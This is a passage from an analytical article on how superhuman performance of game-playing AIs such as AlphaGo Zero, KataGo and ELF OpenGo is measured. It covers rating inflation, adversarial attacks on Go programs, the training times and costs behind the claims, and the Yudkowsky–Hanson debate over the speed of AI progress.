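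| Mithraaaa, one of the two top-rated people | 256 | 73.8% | 180 |
| shimatetsu, the other | 50 | 64.0% | 100 |

The settings differ in K, a number that controls how far each game moves a rating. With K at 10, a rating reflects roughly the last 40 games, and Straka and colleagues estimate a 0.3% chance that another player deserved at least as high a rating. With K at 40, a rating reflects only about the last ten games, so although the size of the lead hardly changes, the evidence for it is much noisier and that chance rises to 25%.

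Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman, although the best human players still beat it in roughly a quarter to a third of their games. Its lead is a tenth of the one claimed for AlphaGo Zero, but hundreds of games against the strongest players support it. The lead may be small partly because hidden information leaves more to chance. Even players rated below 80 on the site's scale won 12% of their games against the agent.

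Straka and colleagues compared training methods by running separate tournaments among their own checkpoints, and they labelled the results "local Elo". They did not try to extend the human scale down to those checkpoints, so the paper has no crossing time that depends on mixing the two scales.

### Matches and online ranks

Like AlphaGo Master's winning streak, ELF OpenGo's 20–0 record against four Korean professionals sets only a minimum for its lead over them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) lists the players' world rankings at the time as 3, 5, 23 and 30. It calculates that the result supports a win rate of at least 83%, or a lead of about 280 Elo points. ELF searched 80,000 positions per move in these games, so the result doesn't apply to the much smaller search budgets used in training.

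An online platform provides more games, but its ranks are hard to convert to other scales. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, Liu and Wang (2026) trained a Go program called QZero for five months on seven graphics cards, without tree search. They tested it against people on a platform with ranks from 18 kyu, the lowest, to 9 dan, and it settled at 5 dan. This is good evidence that QZero plays about as well as that platform's human 5-dan players.

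Liu and Wang then estimated that 5 dan on the platform corresponds to 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. They compared this with about 2,200 for the original AlphaGo's network without search and 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's. But those two ratings come from DeepMind's tournaments, where the scale is anchored to Fan Hui's rating, and no player connects those tournaments to QZero's platform. The apparent gap of about 1,000 points between QZero and AlphaGo Zero's raw network therefore mixes two scales and can't predict the result of a match between them.

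The same rank can have very different Elo values. On DeepMind's 2016 scale, Crazy Stone had a rating of 1,929 and a rank of 6 dan on KGS. One rank there was worth about 230 points, so 5 dan would be about 1,700. The European Go Federation's ranks give a much higher figure. In the forum thread *Humans vs. Alpha Go Zero* (2021), a user called gennan put a European 1-dan player at about 1,900 Elo and gave the federation's new formula for expected scores:

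expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(β₂ − β₁)), with β = −7 · ln(3300 − G)

where G is a player's rating on the federation's own scale. A 1-dan player has G = 2,100 and a 5-dan player G = 2,500. The difference in β is 7 · ln(1200/800) = 2.84, or about 490 Elo points, which puts a European 5-dan player near 2,390.

A 5-dan rank could therefore mean a rating anywhere from 1,700 to 2,390, and QZero comes out above or below AlphaGo's raw network depending on which value is used. Liu and Wang's conclusion that QZero performs comparably to AlphaGo also applies only to that network, not to the full program with search that beat Fan Hui. Running another program's raw network, such as KataGo's, on the same platform would be a more informative test.

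How much a high online rank shows about a program's strength also depends on who plays on the platform. In Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces, DeepMind's program DeepNash reached a top-three rank on the Gravon platform in 2022. Yet Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) write in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* that earlier efforts costing millions of dollars had failed to match top humans. If they count DeepNash among those efforts, they don't accept its rank as evidence that it matched top humans.

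Sokota and colleagues describe their program, trained for a few thousand dollars, as "vastly superhuman". It takes a long match to show a lead that large. If a program won 18 of 20 games against a leading player, for example, the 95% confidence interval for its lead would still run from about 130 to 760 Elo points.

### Handicap games

A handicap brings a one-sided score back towards 50%, where a few dozen games are enough for a useful measurement. But the handicap is hard to convert into Elo points.

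Lee Sedol played his farewell match in December 2019 against HanDol, a South Korean Go program. He won the first game, with a two-stone handicap, after the program blundered. He then lost an even game and another two-stone game. If two stones made the sides roughly equal, HanDol's lead would be about 400 to 740 points, based on the 200 to 370 points per stone implied by DeepMind's ratings. That is well below AlphaGo Zero's supposed lead of 1,500, but one win and one loss with two stones are far too few games to establish equality, and HanDol was a different program.

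European records support pookpooi's suggestion that a stone is worth more Elo at higher levels. One rank is roughly one stone. According to gennan, the records show that a 15-kyu player beats a 14-kyu player in about 43% of games, a gap of roughly 50 Elo points, while a 6-dan player beats a 7-dan player in only about 25%, a gap of roughly 200. The records don't extend to players far above the best humans, so nobody knows what a stone is worth at that level.

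Another user in the thread gave Leela Zero version #125 four stones against a newer KataGo network, and Leela Zero won 6–4. That version was stronger than some professionals, so the result could suggest that KataGo was more than four stones above them. But gennan objected that Leela Zero had never trained for handicap games and that its trouble with ladders gave KataGo another advantage. A professional would have neither problem and might need fewer stones.

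He preferred to vary komi, the points White receives for moving second. Players could increase their own compensation until they won half their games against KataGo, which would measure their distance from it in points, a much finer unit than whole stones. Anyone could do this at home. Another user wondered whether very large compensation would encourage players to mirror KataGo's moves. Even if that caused no trouble, the result would still have to be converted from points into a winning chance in an even game.

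### Perfect play as the fixed point

For some small games, researchers can compute perfect play and use it to anchor Elo ratings. In Hex, each player tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides of the board. Draws are impossible, and the first player can always win with perfect play. In 2021, Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style agents on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and measured their Elo ratings relative to perfect play, which he set at zero.

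If an agent moves first in half its games against a perfect player, it can score at most 50%, because it loses every game in which it moves second. Suppose it also fails to win a fraction x of the games in which it moves first. Its overall score is

(1 − x) / 2

An agent that loses a tenth of its winning positions scores 45% against perfect play, which puts it 35 Elo points below. An agent that loses half of them scores 25%, or 191 points below. Early checkpoints that lose every game still have to be rated through a chain of games between agents. But the top of the scale can't drift upward, however long training continues.

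Anchoring the scale to a perfect player doesn't directly connect it to people. On a 3×3 board, a careful person can also play perfectly, so no program can be superhuman. On larger boards, people would still have to play the agents or the perfect player to be placed on the scale. Nobody can compute perfect play for chess or full-sized Go.

An opponent that had studied an agent's mistakes might beat it more often than a perfect player would. When a perfect player moves second in Hex, every move loses against correct play, so it has no reason to prefer a move that would confuse the agent.

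### Opponents trained to find weaknesses

In the 2021 forum thread, a user called Pippen argued that Go programs always have blind spots, and that professionals with enough time could exploit them to win one game in a hundred. Another user, Brady, offered to bet against this. He thought Lee Sedol's win in Seoul was the last even game a reasonably powerful Go program would ever lose to a person. A year and a half later, Wang and colleagues published an attack that showed Pippen's estimate was far too low.

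Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, using a method similar to self-play. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict the replies. Their first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early and beat it in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. They then blocked that trick and trained a second attacker.

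The second one lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo usually gives itself more than a 99% chance of winning until shortly before the capture, often until the very last move. More search makes the attack less reliable, but doesn't stop it:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
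| 4,096 lines | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million lines | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million lines | 50 | 72% |

Searching ten million lines per move takes KataGo more than an hour on an expensive home computer. Training the attacker took 14% as much computation as training KataGo, and a version trained with about half of the attacker's computation already won 94% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 lines per move. Yet the attacker plays Go so badly that it loses to human amateurs.

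Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength from ELF's match. They assumed that ELF would beat the best human at least 90% of the time, which put it about 400 points above the top goratings.org rating of 3,845. They added 150 points for ELF's final version and used that rating to place an early KataGo network of similar strength. They then subtracted 823 points for a match against a newer network and 834 for a smaller search budget, which gave the newer network a rating of about 2,740 without search. Adding 1,762 points for a search of 512 lines brought it to 4,500.

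Many of these steps use games among KataGo's own networks, so self-play inflation could distort them. But the large steps down and up nearly cancel, leaving KataGo with 512 lines only about 100 points above ELF's final version. The figure of 4,500 therefore depends mainly on the assumption about ELF. Twenty games are only enough to show a win rate of at least 83%, not 90%.

The estimate of 2,740 without search is more likely to be inflated, but separate results on KGS support it. Bots running a nearly identical network without search ranked between 31st and 35th there, among some of Europe's top 100 players. That is roughly the level of a weak professional, as the estimate implies.

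People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, learned the strategy by studying the attacker's games and carried it out without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS, and even won after giving it nine handicap stones. A professional with nine stones would beat practically any person or program. Other players have since used the same idea against ELF, Leela Zero and other programs.

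A score of 90% corresponds to a lead of about 380 Elo points. If Pelrine's rating came only from these games, it would be far above every professional's. No set of ratings can represent all the results, because they form a circle: amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs.

KataGo's high rating can still be right as an average. Suppose a program scores 96.9% against each of 99 opponents with the same rating, which puts it 600 points above them. If a hundredth opponent with that rating joins the pool and beats the program in 97% of games, the program's average score drops only to 96.0%, and its lead shrinks to about 550 points. If the hundredth opponent never joins the pool, the program's rating doesn't change.

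Self-play almost inevitably leaves out such opponents, because both sides have the same blind spots. Still, the ratings predicted human results well for years. People had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before their work. The predictions failed only for players who had learned the attack, much as the Capture the Flag agents became beatable once the testers had studied their routes.

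KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from positions with these rings. The original attacker soon stopped winning against the new networks, but retrained versions of it won again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later networks and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it.

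| Defended network | New attack | KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | ring | 4,096 lines | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | ring | 4,096 lines | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 lines | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 lines | 56% |
| After nine rounds | small group inside the ring | 65,536 lines | 42% |
| After nine rounds | long ring | 512 lines | 81% |

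Wang and colleagues reported the first result, and Tseng and colleagues reported the others. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training that attacker took 6% as much computation as training KataGo. The defences help, since win rates of 42% and 56% at 65,536 lines are well below what the first ring attack achieved at larger budgets. But a person can still learn the newer attacks.

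Tseng and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, to professional strength, and it too lost to ring attacks. They concluded that the network design was not the cause of the weakness and suspected self-play itself, because playing only an equal that chooses moves the same way may discourage exploration.

AlphaZero has exploitable weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues report that a separate team trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero made with DeepMind's original code. The attacker won 90% of games when the copy played without search and 65% when it searched 800 lines per move. The copy's strength in human terms is uncertain. Wang and colleagues' estimates range from 3,174 to 3,813 on the goratings.org scale, depending on whether they used GnuGo or Pachi as the anchor and how much search Pachi had. The lower figure would place the copy among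 the world's top 300 players, and the higher one would place it almost level with the best.

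## How many hours to superhuman play

DeepMind's published training times show how long its programs took to surpass other programs, so they compare the programs with humans only indirectly. Facebook's time for ELF OpenGo gives a slightly more direct comparison, because Facebook judged the program against a prototype that had beaten human professionals.

| Program | Opponent passed | Training time | Training steps | Search per move in the test games | Evidence |
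|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | AlphaGo Lee | 36 hours | about 350,000 | 0.4 s | Rating curve, then a 100–0 match at 72 hours |
| AlphaZero (chess) | Stockfish 8 | 4 hours | 300,000 | 1 s | Tournament that included Stockfish |
| AlphaZero (shogi) | Elmo | under 2 hours | 110,000 | 1 s | Tournament that included Elmo |
| AlphaZero (Go, 2017 figures) | AlphaGo Lee | 8 hours | 165,000 | 1 s | Tournament that included AlphaGo Lee |
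| AlphaZero (Go, 2018 figures) | AlphaGo Lee | 30 hours | 74,000 | 1 s | Rating games, as in 2017 |
| ELF OpenGo (Go) | Human professionals, by way of the prototype | 9 days | about 840,000 | 1,600 lines | Games against the prototype |

The step counts for AlphaGo Zero and ELF OpenGo are estimates that assume a steady pace.

AlphaGo Zero's 36 hours is the least certain of DeepMind's times. Silver and colleagues took it from the rating curve and report no games between AlphaGo Lee and a 36-hour checkpoint. The checkpoints had 0.4 seconds per move, while AlphaGo Lee's published rating comes from games at five seconds per move. This probably made AlphaGo Zero appear to pass AlphaGo Lee later than it would have with equal time per move, but self-play inflation could have made it appear to pass earlier. The match at 72 hours shows that AlphaGo Zero had passed AlphaGo Lee by then.

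In the AlphaZero preprint's abstract, Silver and colleagues also claim more broadly that AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. They give no time in the abstract of the 2018 paper. By then, DeepMind's figure for passing AlphaGo Lee was 30 hours, so the 24-hour claim would have been hard to defend for Go.

### Why the Go figure changed

The AlphaZero preprint reported that the program passed AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours of training, but the 2018 paper reported 30 hours, even though it took less than half as many training steps. In a post to a computer Go mailing list, *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) noted that the length of the whole run had also changed and asked whether it was a misprint.

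| AlphaZero's Go training | 2017 preprint | 2018 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Total steps | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Total time | 34 hours | 13 days |
| Total games | 21 million | 140 million |
| New games per step | 30 | 200 |
| Passed AlphaGo Lee after | 8 hours, 165,000 steps | 30 hours, 74,000 steps |
| Games played by then, at a steady pace | about 5 million | about 15 million |
| Final score against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60% | 61% |

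A misprint is unlikely, because DeepMind (2018) repeated both the 30 hours and the 13 days in its account for general readers, and the figures within each paper are roughly consistent. In one paper, 700,000 steps take 34 hours, so 165,000 steps would take 8 hours. In the other, 700,000 steps take 13 days, so 74,000 steps would take about 33 hours, close to the reported 30. The two papers therefore seem to describe different training runs.

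DeepMind didn't explain the change, but the number of new games per training step probably accounts for much of it. Facebook put this ratio at 7 for AlphaGo Zero, 13 for ELF OpenGo and 30 for AlphaZero's 2017 run. ELF's training suffered when the ratio fell well below 10, probably because the network began to memorise the games it had. With 200 new games per step, AlphaZero's 2018 network had much more varied material to learn from. That could explain why it needed fewer steps to pass AlphaGo Lee but more games and hours.

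DeepMind also changed the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights. The preprint used one schedule for all three games, but in 2018 Silver and colleagues listed the schedule among the settings that differed between games.

The 2018 run used only 16 chips to train the network, down from 64, but this can't be the main reason Go training was so slow. Chess training also used 16 chips and finished 700,000 steps in 9 hours, about 35 times as fast as Go. A Go board has between five and six times as many points as a chessboard has squares, which is far too small a difference to explain the gap in speed.

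The longer run doesn't seem to have produced a much stronger program. AlphaZero scored 60% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero after 34 hours of training, and 61% after 13 days. Some improvement is possible, because the first score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points and the two matches had different time controls. Still, DeepMind's times for passing the same opponent differ almost fourfold, depending on the training setup.

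### What inflation does to a crossing time

AlphaZero's 4-hour figure doesn't depend on the rating DeepMind assigned to Stockfish, since fixing Stockfish at 3,000 or 4,000 would have moved the whole curve with it. Self-play inflation also has little effect on when the curve crosses Stockfish's rating. A checkpoint that scores 50% against Stockfish gets about the same rating as Stockfish, however far apart the other checkpoints are. The crossing can still shift a little, because BayesElo matches Stockfish's total score against all the checkpoints, not its score against each one.

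When AlphaZero passed the best humans is much less certain. No person played in the tournament, so estimating that time means reading the curve several hundred Elo points below Stockfish, where inflation does matter.

As an invented example, suppose a chess program improves quickly at first and slowly later, and self-play doubles every rating difference. The best human is rated 2,850 and the baseline program 3,400. The third column of the table is for the case where the developers have fixed only the baseline's rating. The fourth is for the case where they have fixed only a weak program's rating, at 2,000 points, and the baseline hasn't played any of the checkpoints.

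| Training time | True rating | Curve with the baseline fixed at 3,400 | Curve with a weak program fixed at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,000 | 600 | 2,000 |
| 2 hours | 2,900 | 2,400 | 3,800 |
| 3 hours | 3,250 | 3,100 | 4,500 |
| 4 hours | 3,400 | 3,400 | 4,800 |
| 6 hours | 3,460 | 3,520 | 4,920 |
| 9 hours | 3,490 | 3,580 | 4,980 |
| Passes the best human | 1 h 57 min | 2 h 39 min | 1 h 28 min |
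| Passes the baseline | 4 h | 4 h | 1 h 47 min |

(The crossing times assume straight lines between the rows.)

If the baseline's rating is held fixed, inflation makes the early versions look too weak, so the program seems to pass the best human 42 minutes later than it did. The time at which it passes the baseline is still correct. If a weak program's rating is held fixed instead, every later version looks too strong, and the program seems to pass both the best human and the baseline too early. The error is larger for the baseline because the true curve is flatter there.

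AlphaZero's chess curve resembles the third column because its fixed player, Stockfish, is well above human level. Inflation would therefore make AlphaZero appear to reach human level later than it did. If strength against Stockfish carries over to games against people, AlphaZero took at most 4 hours to pass the best humans, and probably less.

AlphaGo Zero's training curve is closer to the case in the fourth column. The outside programs with fixed ratings were AlphaGo Fan and weaker programs, all rated below AlphaGo Lee, so rating inflation could have made the 36-hour estimate for passing AlphaGo Lee too early.

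The time to superhuman play also depends on where humans are placed on the scale, which is uncertain. The example puts the best human 550 points below the baseline program, but the cautious conversion from CCRL to FIDE ratings put Carlsen only about 340 points below Stockfish 8. With that smaller gap, the hypothetical program would pass the best human after 2 hours and 27 minutes instead of 1 hour and 57 minutes.

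On the flat part of a curve, a small rating error can greatly change the time needed to pass an opponent. If the baseline in the example were 50 points stronger, the program would take 5 hours and 40 minutes to pass it instead of 4 hours. If the best human were 50 points stronger, passing them would take only about three minutes longer. The training time needed to beat a strong program therefore depends heavily on which version of that program the developers chose.

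### Uneven curves

Facebook's ELF OpenGo paper rates the same networks twice by chaining together matches between neighbouring checkpoints, once with a checkpoint every 25,000 steps and once with one every 50,000. The chain with more links gave higher ratings, as expected from self-play inflation. The curve with more checkpoints would therefore reach a given human rating earlier in training.

Chained ratings can also hide setbacks. The researchers tried a second method, Nash averaging, which rates each checkpoint against a mixture of checkpoints that no single checkpoint can beat on average. It showed the network getting weaker between about 300,000 and 400,000 steps, a decline that did not appear in the chained ratings.

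ELF's win rate against its prototype, a fixed opponent, rose over the run but varied a lot from one checkpoint to the next, even after the researchers reduced the learning rate. So the first checkpoint to rank above an opponent may do so only by chance. In the invented example, a checkpoint 50 points above the trend would pass the baseline about 20 minutes early.

The 2018 AlphaZero paper gives the times at which the program "first outperformed" each opponent. Silver and colleagues also report similar performance in all their independent training runs, which makes it unlikely that the final results were a fluke. However, runs that ended at similar strength could still have overtaken each opponent at different times.

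AlphaGo Zero's games give a rough check on its early progress that doesn't rely on ratings. Silver and colleagues describe its play at 3 hours as greedy capturing, much like a human beginner's. By 19 hours it had learned the fundamentals of influence, territory, and which groups of stones live or die. Within the first 24 hours it also beat a player that used the same type of network but was trained on human games. These stages are consistent with AlphaGo Zero reaching professional strength sometime on the second day, but they don't show the exact hour.

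### What the hours measured

AlphaZero's training time depended mostly on how quickly its chips could play games. If each chip works on one move at a time, the time needed is

T = G · m · s / N

where G is the number of games, m the average number of moves per game, s the time per move in seconds and N the number of chips. DeepMind published every term except m, so the formula can be checked by asking whether it gives sensible game lengths.

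| AlphaZero run | Games | Time per move | Chips playing games | Training time | Moves per game implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 0.04 s | 5,000 | 9 hours | 92 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 0.08 s | 5,000 | 12 hours | 113 |
| Go, 2017 | 21 million | 0.2 s | 5,000 | 34 hours | 146 |
| Go, 2018 | 140 million | 0.2 s | 5,000 | 13 days | 201 |

All four game lengths are reasonable, counting each side's moves separately and allowing for resignations, which is further evidence that neither Go time is a misprint. With half as many chips, each run would have taken about twice as long.

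The 4 hours in chess would have taken a single first-generation TPU 20,000 hours, or 2.3 years, and the full 9-hour run about five years. Silver and colleagues consider such a TPU roughly as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card of the time, so someone with one card could have expected a similar wait. These figures include only the chips that played the games, not the second-generation TPUs that trained the network.

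The four hours DeepMind's researchers waited for AlphaZero to pass Stockfish give very little indication of how much experience the program needed. If it played at a steady pace, it had played about 20 million chess games by then, which would take a person playing ten games a day more than 5,000 years. Facebook's researchers likewise found that ELF needed orders of magnitude more games than a professional to reach the same level.

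McAllester (2020) estimated in *AlphaZero Results* that AlphaGo Zero's three-day run contained about eight years of thinking time, which means roughly 1,000 searches ran in parallel. His estimate implies about 130 moves per game; at 200 moves, the total would be about 12 years. Silver and colleagues didn't publish how many machines played the games, so the total computation used in the run is unknown.

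Training hours can be a misleading measure of how fast a method learns, as DeepMind's two Go programs show. AlphaGo Zero passed AlphaGo Lee in 36 hours, and AlphaZero did it in 8 hours according to the preprint. If each program played games at a steady pace, AlphaGo Zero had played about 2.5 million games by then, with 1,600 simulated lines per move, and AlphaZero about 5 million with 800. The two had therefore done almost the same amount of search, assuming their games were equally long. In its 2018 run, AlphaZero did about three times as much search before it passed AlphaGo Lee.

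AlphaGo Zero got more training positions out of each game because it also used rotated and reflected copies of the board. Silver and colleagues estimate that this gave it eight times as much data.

The number of hours needed also depends on the software. Facebook's researchers trained two small Go networks for 12 hours each, one with AlphaGo Zero's promotion test and one with AlphaZero's continual updates, and the AlphaZero version won their match 100–0. The researchers attributed the win to the AlphaZero version producing games faster on the same hardware.

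Training time also depends on the learning-rate schedule. ELF's researchers lowered the learning rate after every 500,000 steps. In hindsight, they thought 250,000 steps at each rate could have been enough to reach similar strength. That would have cut the 16-day run to about eight days with the same machines and learning method.

### Work outside the clock

None of the published hours include the experiments that made the training runs work. Before AlphaGo Zero's three-day run, DeepMind trained another network in a preliminary run and used it to tune the search settings. DeepMind then used the network from the three-day run to retune those settings for the 40-day run.

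DeepMind reused AlphaGo Zero's search settings for all three of AlphaZero's games, so its chess training began with values that earlier Go runs had helped to find. AlphaZero learned chess without human games, but DeepMind already knew which kind of network and search would probably succeed.

The network design alone made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Adding shortcut connections between the network's layers improved AlphaGo's rating by more than 600 points. Using one network instead of two to choose moves and evaluate positions added about another 600. These ratings come from games between closely related programs, so the gains may be inflated. Even if both were halved, together they would equal AlphaGo Lee's published lead over AlphaGo Fan.

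The AlphaGo Zero paper contrasts the 36 hours AlphaGo Zero took to surpass AlphaGo Lee with the several months AlphaGo Lee took to train. The comparison can't show how much more efficient the new method was without the amount of hardware each system used. DeepMind also used what it learned during those months to design AlphaGo Zero.

DeepMind's papers left out some of this knowledge, including the value of a setting that controls how far the search explores moves the network considers unlikely. Facebook's researchers had to find out by experiment what DeepMind already knew. They compared three values in shortened training runs, and 1.5 was clearly better than 0.5 or 5. ELF's 16 days don't include those experiments either.

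### What the reproductions cost

The later Go programs reached a similar or somewhat lower level with very different amounts of computation.

| Run | Chips playing games | Duration | Chip-hours | Games | Level at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | not published | 3 days | unknown | 4.9 million | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | not published | 40 days | unknown | 29 million | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
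| AlphaZero, Go, 2017 | 5,000 TPUs | 34 hours | 170,000 | 21 million | 60% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| AlphaZero, Go, 2018 | 5,000 TPUs | 13 days | 1,560,000 | 140 million | 61% against the three-day AlphaGo Zero |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 V100 GPUs | 16 days | 768,000 | 20 million | 60% against a prototype that had beaten professionals 20–0 |
| KataGo, 2019 | up to 28 V100 GPUs | 19 days | at most 12,800 | not stated | about equal to ELF OpenGo |

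The chip-hours are only roughly comparable. Facebook estimates that one of its V100s, a data-centre graphics card from Nvidia, played games about half as fast as one of AlphaGo Zero's TPUs.

The figure of nine days for ELF to reach superhuman play relies on a comparison with the prototype that beat the four professionals. After training that prototype, Facebook trained ELF from scratch and tested it at 1,600 lines against the prototype and two of the prototype's earlier versions, one at the level of a strong amateur and one at the level of a typical professional. ELF matched the full prototype after roughly a million steps, which would be day 10 or 11 if training ran at a steady pace.

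That is slightly later than nine days, but the two times don't necessarily conflict. The prototype was probably well above the professionals it had beaten, so ELF could have passed the professionals before it passed the prototype. ELF itself played none of the 20 games. Facebook's researchers "hypothesize" that it is superhuman because it is stronger than the prototype. Some of ELF's lead over the prototype could be self-play inflation, but given the prototype's record, the inflation would have to be large to matter.

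Facebook can't repeat the prototype's training because the researchers changed the code during the run. The comparison between ELF and human players therefore depends on games against a single network from that run, although anyone can download the network and play against it.

Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo reached ELF's strength with far less hardware. KataGo's 19-day run used at most 12,800 GPU-hours. Facebook released the version of ELF from 1.29 million steps, about 660,000 GPU-hours into its run, which is roughly 50 times as many and agrees with Jane Street's own estimate of the saving. But ELF reached that point in about 14 days, so a ranking by elapsed time would put KataGo behind ELF even though it used far fewer GPU-hours.

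The same KataGo run also passed the level of an earlier one-week run in a little over three days, with slightly less hardware. Jane Street attributes the speedup to major bug fixes and minor optimisations.

The comparison between KataGo and human players was less direct than ELF's. In 2019, it depended on KataGo being as strong as ELF, ELF being stronger than its prototype, and the prototype's results in 20 games against humans.

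Leela Zero and Leela Chess Zero have no comparable training times because the number of days depended largely on how many volunteers took part. Facebook's paper describes Leela Zero as superhuman and puts Minigo at a similar level. But the ELF prototype beat Leela Zero's April 2018 version 980–18, with 50 seconds per move on each side. That is a lead of about 700 Elo points, so programs that both count as "superhuman" can differ greatly in strength.

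### What counts as human level in newer claims

Developers of newer systems also use very different standards for human level. Liu and Wang trained QZero for five months on seven graphics cards, which comes to about 25,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as KataGo's 2019 run. Yet QZero reached only a good amateur level, while KataGo had matched a program that was probably stronger than the best professionals. The five months are QZero's whole training period, not the time it took to reach human level.

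Sokota and colleagues report that training their Stratego program cost a few thousand dollars. A dollar figure is a better guide than hours to whether others could afford to repeat the training, because developers can shorten the hours by renting more machines. But the price of the same computation changes from year to year, so a cost in dollars is hard to compare with DeepMind's runs from 2017.

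Straka and colleagues based their claim for Generals.io on first place among the people on the public ladder, a much lower standard than beating Stockfish. The chess program in the invented example would have become superhuman after 2 hours and 15 minutes by the Generals.io standard, a lead of 137 points over the best human, and after 4 hours if it had to pass the baseline program.

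## What the claims were used to argue about the speed of AI progress

People soon cited the training hours as evidence in an older argument about whether AI would pass quickly through the range of human ability. If it did, people might have little time between the first systems that matched them and systems that far surpassed them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson had already debated this at length in exchanges published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" refers to a single AI system suddenly pulling far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky took the possibility seriously, while Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements by many firms.

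### Yudkowsky's argument

Within days of the AlphaGo Zero paper, Yudkowsky (2017) argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the program was some evidence for his side. His argument has five premises, which depend on different things.

| Yudkowsky's premise | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it | The program finishing above humans and above versions that learned from human games |
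| One lab achieved this with a simple design, without components from a wider market | Hardware and expertise that few others had |
| Go programs went from never beating a professional to far above professionals in two years | The dates, and the programs finishing above humans |
| Three days of training covered what had taken people centuries | Mostly hardware |
| A general AI should be able to advance at least as fast as this narrow one | Whether other fields resemble Go |

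The claim about human knowledge has the strongest support. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master, whose training started from human games, and a direct match can be interpreted without a rating scale. Yudkowsky also took the result as a sign that people's accumulated skills are poor, but this is less clear. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said in MIT Technology Review's *AlphaGo Zero Shows Machines Can Become Superhuman Without Any Help* (2017) that the program rediscovered the best known plays before finding better ones. Many human ideas about Go were therefore good, even though AlphaGo Zero learned without them.

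The four TPUs that Yudkowsky mentions at the start are the chips AlphaGo Zero used to play matches. Training took far more, and Hassabis estimated that developing the program involved around 15 people and probably millions of dollars' worth of computing. Yudkowsky acknowledged that DeepMind's chips or its expertise might explain why others couldn't immediately build the same thing.

DeepMind's lead didn't last long. By May 2018, about seven months after the paper, Facebook's Go program had won 20–0 against top professionals. But DeepMind had published its method, and a lab that kept a similar method secret might stay ahead longer.

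The two years run from October 2015, when AlphaGo Fan became the first program to beat a professional without a handicap, to October 2017. AlphaGo Master's 60 straight wins are enough to show that Go programs had surpassed human players by then. Yudkowsky's phrase "so strongly superhuman" needs a rating scale, but his argument would be about as strong with a lead of 600 points as with 1,500. He had expected sudden gains to come mainly from AI systems improving themselves, but Go programs had advanced this quickly without self-improvement. He admitted that he had lost money betting against AlphaGo's rate of improvement.

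Comparing three days with centuries makes AlphaGo Zero look fast partly because DeepMind ran many games at once. Counting games removes the effect of hardware, but the result depends on whether the program is compared with one person or with all Go players. Its 4.9 million games are far more than one person could play in a lifetime, but surely many fewer than all Go players have played over the centuries. Yudkowsky was comparing the program with all Go players, and by that measure it still looks efficient.

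The most doubtful premise is that other fields resemble Go. A Go program can play as many practice games as its chips allow, and the rules always determine who won. More chips can't speed up a clinical trial in the same way.

Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. He suggested that his opponents might now have to assume the real world contains facts that AI would learn slowly, however fast it could think. He wanted them to write this assumption down, because being wrong about it could be disastrous. He also granted that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if progress could be this fast without general ability, it would be strange to expect slow, field-by-field progress from systems that had it.

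### Hanson's reply

Hanson praised AlphaGo Zero's developers but thought the program was weak evidence about general AI. His reply goes roughly like this:

1. The dispute is about whether one small system could outgrow the rest of the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. AI has often made rapid progress on narrow tasks, but its average progress over all tasks has been slow.
2. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero adds one more.
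3. Even with these tools, programmers solve most problems by combining many of them in complicated ways. Managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right few tools.
4. One more simple tool therefore says little about whether a few such tools could run a whole economy. Hanson had never claimed that people had already found them all.
5. The complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

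None of these steps depends on Elo ratings, training hours or hardware. Hanson could accept that AlphaGo Zero was 1,500 points above the best humans and still reply the same way, so showing that the curves were inflated would do little to strengthen his reply.

A better objection to Hanson is that AlphaGo Zero made Go programming simpler. Earlier programs had combined many parts designed specially for Go, and DeepMind replaced most of them with one network and a search. A better tool removed complexity that Hanson considered unavoidable. Hanson can answer that this happened in one game with fixed rules, so the disagreement depends on whether better tools keep removing such complexity in broader tasks.

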